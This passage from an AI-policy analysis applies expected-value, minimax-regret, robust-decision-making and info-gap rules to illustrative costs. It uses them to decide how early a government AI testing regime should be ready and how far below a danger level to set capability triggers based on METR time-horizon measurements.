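The expected-value formula for dates gives a best percentile of 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%, so the regime should be ready in one year. The late part of the forecast doesn't affect this answer, whether the 90th percentile is 10 years away or 60.

Under minimax regret, the late part matters a great deal. If the regime is ready in t years, the regret is 9(t − 1) if AI arrives in one year and 23 − t if it arrives in 23. The two are equal when

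t = (9 × 1 + 23) ÷ 10 = 3.2 years

That is later than the median, so a regulator who followed the rule would expect to be late more often than not, even though a year late is nine times as bad as a year early. This happens because the rule gives the 23-year case the same weight as the one-year case. If the regulator excluded arrival after 13 years as too unlikely, the answer would fall to 2.2 years. Moving the early end of the range from one year to today would lower the answer almost as much, because a one-year change at the early end has the same effect as a nine-year change at the late end.

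An analyst using robust decision making (RDM) would compare particular plans, such as readiness in one year and in three. If AI arrives in one year, the later date costs 18 units more. If AI arrives in three years or more, the earlier date costs 2 units more. Counting only these cases, the earlier date is better if the chance of arrival in one year is above 2 ÷ (2 + 18), or 10%. This threshold is demanding because it leaves out arrivals in the second and third years, most of which also favour being ready early. The forecast puts 40% of the probability in those two years. If that 40% is evenly spread, readiness in one year costs about 4 units less on average, so the forecast would have to be badly wrong to change the choice.

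For info-gap analysis, the best estimate is the median of three years, and the range of possible arrival dates starts no earlier than today. Suppose the limit on losses is 9 units. If the regime is ready in one year, arrival today causes a loss of 9, so the loss can exceed the limit only if AI arrives more than ten years from now. The plan is therefore robust to an error of seven years. With a regime ready in three years, the loss exceeds the limit if AI arrives more than one year earlier than estimated. If the government will tolerate a loss of 18, the most robust choice is to have the regime ready in two years.

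Sniedovich's complaint about poor starting estimates is partly valid here, but only for late estimates. With a limit of 9 units, any best estimate up to five years leads to readiness in one year, while a best estimate of ten years leads to readiness in six.

| Rule | What the regulator has to supply besides the costs | Ready in |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | The date of the 10th percentile | 1 year |
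| Minimax regret | A range from 1 to 23 years | 3.2 years |
| Minimax regret | A range from 1 to 13 years | 2.2 years |
| RDM, comparing two dates | Whether arrival in one year has more or less than a 10% chance | 1 year if more, 3 if less |
| Info-gap | A best estimate of 3 years and a tolerable loss of 9 | 1 year |
| Info-gap | A best estimate of 3 years and a tolerable loss of 18 | 2 years |

The expected-value and RDM answers agree because both compare the same costs. The minimax and info-gap answers depend on a number that is not in the forecast, and a regulator could reach almost any date between one and three years away by choosing that number.

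### Comparing a staged plan

So far the regulator has had to pick a date. A staged plan avoids this. The government keeps a small team and drafts the legal powers now, at 0.2 units a year, and finishes the regime only after a warning. Suppose the warning comes too late to be ready in time, and dangerous models exist for half a year before the regime works. That costs 4.5 units whenever it happens. These are the losses if AI arrives in one, three or 23 years:

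| Plan | 1 year | 3 years | 23 years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready in 1 year | 0 | 2 | 22 | 12.9 |
| Ready in 3 years | 18 | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| Staged plan | 4.7 | 5.1 | 9.1 | 5.1 |

The staged plan always costs something, but its largest regret is the smallest of the three plans. If AI takes 23 years to arrive, the staged plan is the cheapest, and a government that built everything in the first year would have spent 12.9 units more than it needed to. The staged plan also does well in an info-gap analysis. It stays within a limit of 9 units if AI arrives at any time from today to 22.5 years away, compared with ten years for the regime that is ready in one year.

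Under the expected-value rule, the answer depends on the late tail, which had no influence when the regulator was only choosing a date. Analysts often replace a forecast with its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, weighted at 30%, 40% and 30%. With those weights the staged plan has the lowest average cost. If a regulator thinks a 23-year wait is much less likely, building now is cheaper:

| Chance of arrival in 1, 3 and 23 years | Ready in 1 year | Ready in 3 years | Staged plan |
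|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 7.4 | 11.4 | 6.2 |
| 30%, 60%, 10% | 3.4 | 7.4 | 5.4 |

If the chance of arrival in one year stays at 30%, the two best plans, building now and the staged plan, break even when the 23-year case has about a 22% chance. Building now is cheaper if AI arrives within about seven years, and the staged plan is cheaper if it takes longer. Two officials who disagree about whether arrival is two or five years away can therefore agree to build now rather than adopt the staged plan, but they would have reason to disagree if one of them thought arrival was probably decades away.

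The staged plan has the smaller maximum regret only if the country goes unprotected for less than about 11 months after the warning. If the gap lasts a full year, the staged plan costs 9.2, 9.6 and 13.6 units in the three futures. Its largest regret rises to 9.6, while the largest regret of being ready in one year falls to 8.4, so the regulator should build now.

This last result has the flaw that Anderson and Zachary found in Britain's electricity planning. Suppose an official adds a fourth option, being ready in 23 years. Nobody would choose it, because it would cost 198 units if AI arrived next year. But it costs nothing if AI takes 23 years, so every other plan now has a larger regret in that future. The largest regret of being ready in one year rises from 8.4 to 22, while that of the slow staged plan rises only to 13.6, so the regulator switches back to the staged plan. With the half-year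 response, the staged plan wins whether or not the official adds the option.

Another, more sensible new option is to build early but allow cuts later. Building early has a large loss in the 23-year case mainly because the example never lets the government close the laboratory. Suppose the regime is ready in one year, and the government cuts it back to the small team if AI has not arrived after five idle years. The losses in the three futures are then 0, 2 and 12.9 units, and the largest regret is 3.8, lower than the staged plan's 5.1. But if AI arrives just after the cut, in the sixth year, this plan loses 9.5 units, against 3 for readiness in three years. Its largest regret then rises to 6.5, which makes the staged plan better again. Three futures are too few to compare plans like these, so RDM analysts run hundreds.

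### When the lead time is longer than the forecast

A government can't always be ready by the date it wants. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the 18-month wait the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act. Even if the wait had started in December 2026, it would not end until June 2028.

June 2028 is later than all three of the 10th-percentile dates for an Automated Coder that the AI Futures Project gave in August, and later than Kokotajlo's median. In November, Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. People who accept those forecasts would start today whether they plan for the 10th percentile, the 25th or the median, so they don't need to agree on a percentile, at least for measures that take 18 months.

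The lead time sets a minimum percentile in the invented forecast as well. If the cumulative chance of arrival rises evenly between the first and third years, it reaches about 20% after 18 months. A government with an 18-month lead time therefore can't plan for anything earlier than the 20th percentile, and it should start now if it would choose that percentile or a lower one. With a three-year lead time, it should start now for any percentile up to the median. The percentile still affects the start date for someone who expects AI much later. A regulator who shares the LEAP panel's view of AGI could wait years before starting an 18-month programme.

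What the forecast does still affect is how much to pay for speed. Let F be the average chance that AI has arrived during the last six months of the programme. Finishing six months sooner saves 9F for each year of exposure avoided and costs 1 − F for each extra idle year, so the net gain is

(9F − (1 − F)) × ½ = (10F − 1) ÷ 2 units

In the invented forecast, F is about 15%, and finishing in 12 months instead of 18 is worth a quarter of a unit. If F is 50%, it is worth 2 units, or two years' running costs. Officials who agree that the work should start now could therefore still reasonably disagree about overtime, temporary staff and emergency procurement.

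Some parts of a regime take much less time to set up than others. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, as Hashim and colleagues note, although the government's testing programme would start later. The draft is therefore close to a staged plan. If a power to halt models reduces the loss for a year without the laboratory from 9 units to 4, the best planning percentile moves from the 10th to the 20th. Even if the government starts work on the laboratory only on the day AI arrives and takes the full 18 months, the staged plan has the smallest maximum regret, at 6.6 units, against 9.4 for readiness in three years and 11.4 for readiness in one.

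A halting order, however, works only on a model that a company still controls, and officials need a way to find out that the model is dangerous before the government laboratory exists. Outside experts could fill part of this gap. The White House's SI Force has given leading AI developers only weeks, until 31 December 2026, to hire external safety auditors. Auditors chosen that quickly may not be able to do everything a government laboratory could, but they will be in place much sooner.

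### How far below the danger level to set a trigger

In the staged plan, the half year without protection is the gap between the remaining lead time and the length of the warning. A regime that takes 18 months to finish, with a trigger that goes off 12 months before AI reaches the dangerous level, leaves a gap of six months. To close the gap, the regulator has to set the trigger far enough below the danger level that AI takes the whole lead time to cover the distance. If AI ability doubles at a steady rate, that distance is a factor of

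2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues measured, 18 months is five doublings, so the trigger must be 1/32 of the danger level. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, 18 months is 2.6 doublings, so the trigger must be about 1/6 of the danger level.

| Remaining lead time | Margin if ability doubles every 3.6 months | Margin if it doubles every 7 months |
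|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | 32 times | 6 times |
| 24 months | 102 times | 11 times |

Shortening the lead time lets a regulator wait longer before acting. If preparation cuts the remaining work from 18 months to six, the regulator can wait until AI reaches about a third of the danger level instead of 1/32, and will know far more about it by then.

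Suppose the danger level is a time horizon of five years of skilled work, or 10,000 hours. At the current pace, the trigger for an 18-month programme should be about 310 hours, or roughly eight working weeks. METR's trend would reach that in December 2027. A regulator who expected the old pace to return would set the trigger at about 1,700 hours.

If the regulator sets the trigger at 1,700 hours and AI keeps its current pace, the regulator gets nine months' warning and the regime arrives about nine months late, a loss of 6.6 units. If the regulator sets it at 310 hours and progress slows to the old pace, the regime sits idle for 17 months, a loss of 1.4 units. The 310-hour trigger is the better choice if the current pace has more than about an 18% chance of continuing.

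AI progress could also speed up again. If the doubling time fell to 2.4 months, a trigger set 32 times below the danger level would give 12 months of warning instead of 18. The country would then be unprotected for half a year, as in the staged plan above.

Models have already reached the trigger for some dangers. The best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours, and a 32-fold increase over 18 months would bring that to about 860 hours, or five months of work. If a model that can complete five-month projects is dangerous, an 18-month programme that starts today will finish about when such a model appears. Nobody knows where the danger level is, and misplacing it by a factor of ten moves the right trigger date by a year. For anyone confident in the current trend, that is a bigger source of error than the doubling time.

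### Whether anyone can read the trigger

A trigger is useful only if someone can measure it reliably, and time horizons are getting harder to measure. In March, Cotra reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to test the model properly, and for many of the longest ones METR had estimated how long humans take instead of measuring it. If the true horizon had been 66 hours, a regulator relying on the central estimate would have been about nine months behind at the current pace.

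METR warned in May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. It has since added harder tasks, but a trigger at 310 hours would require tasks that take a skilled person about eight weeks, and METR would need several people to finish each one to time it properly. A regulator who wants that trigger in 2027 should pay for those tasks now.

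METR's published results also have gaps, because METR doesn't test every model. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, a minor delay, but METR publishes a result only once the model is public. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, the trigger goes off three months late. The draft SAFE AI Act would address this by having government evaluators test models before companies use them internally.

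The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. For an 18-month lead time, that change alone raises the margin from 10 times to 18 times. ErnestScribbler found that counting the people who tried METR's tasks and failed would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%, or one to two months of progress at the current pace.

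Errors of this last kind cancel out if the regulator defines the danger level on METR's own scale. For example, the regulator could note the measured horizon of a model that narrowly fails a test for dangerous abilities, then set the trigger relative to that. If METR's figures are all too low by the same proportion, the danger level and the trigger are too low together, and the warning lasts as long as intended. The errors remain if the regulator defines the danger level in real human working time, as in the five-year project example.

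A more basic dispute is over what to measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data on how well AI does the work that OpenAI and Google staff give it. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. Critics reply that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some internal tasks may have been impossible.

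A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would use up the whole 18-month lead time at the current pace. So a regulator who sets a danger level using one measure and watches for it using the other could be wrong by a year and a half. Which measure is better probably depends on the danger. Breaking into a computer system has a clear result, like METR's tasks, and models have improved quickly at such tasks. Running a long research programme is messier, and Naam's data may be the better guide to it. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work. A sensible regulator would set a separate trigger for each danger.

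### Changing the invented numbers

The 9 to 1 ratio of costs is the least certain number in the example, because nobody has measured the harm from a year without a testing regime. This is what happens to the recommendations as the cost of a late year changes and everything else stays the same:

| Cost of a year late | Expected value | Minimax regret, range of 1 to 23 years | Info-gap, tolerable loss of 9 | Smallest largest regret among the three plans |
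|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th percentile: 3 years | 12 years | 9 years | Staged plan |
| 3 | 25th percentile: between 1 and 3 years | 6.5 years | 3 years | Staged plan |
| 9 | 10th percentile: 1 year | 3.2 years | 1 year | Staged plan |
| 19 | 5th percentile: under 1 year | 2.1 years | 6 months | Ready in 1 year |
| 99 | 1st percentile: almost at once | 1.2 years | 1 month | Ready in 1 year |

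The RDM threshold for choosing readiness in one year instead of three always equals the expected-value percentile, so it falls from 50% to 1% down the table. Minimax regret gives a date close to the early end of the range only when the ratio is very high. When the two costs are equal, info-gap oddly recommends being ready in nine years, three times the best estimate, because with a generous limit on losses it favors a plan that can cope with very late arrival as well as early arrival.

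The staged plan has the smallest maximum regret as long as each late year counts as a loss of less than about 17 units. With the weights of 30%, 40% and 30%, it also has the lowest average loss as long as that figure is below about 11. A regulator who thinks the right figure is between 5 and 10 would choose the staged plan under either rule, so they don't need a more exact estimate.

Two other inputs matter about as much. One is the cost of the small standing team, which is 0.2 units a year in the example. If it were more than 0.5, half the cost of the full regime, building everything in the first year would have the smaller maximum regret. The other is the assumption that harm builds up evenly, so that six months without protection does half as much damage as a year. If the first dangerous model can cause a disaster on its first day, the staged plan suffers that disaster in every future,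 while a regime that is ready in one year avoids it in all three of the example's futures. A single irreversible loss of about 4 units, on top of the 4.5 that the staged plan already incurs, is enough to make building now the better choice. That loss equals a little over five months of ordinary lateness, and the AI harms that worry people most are larger.
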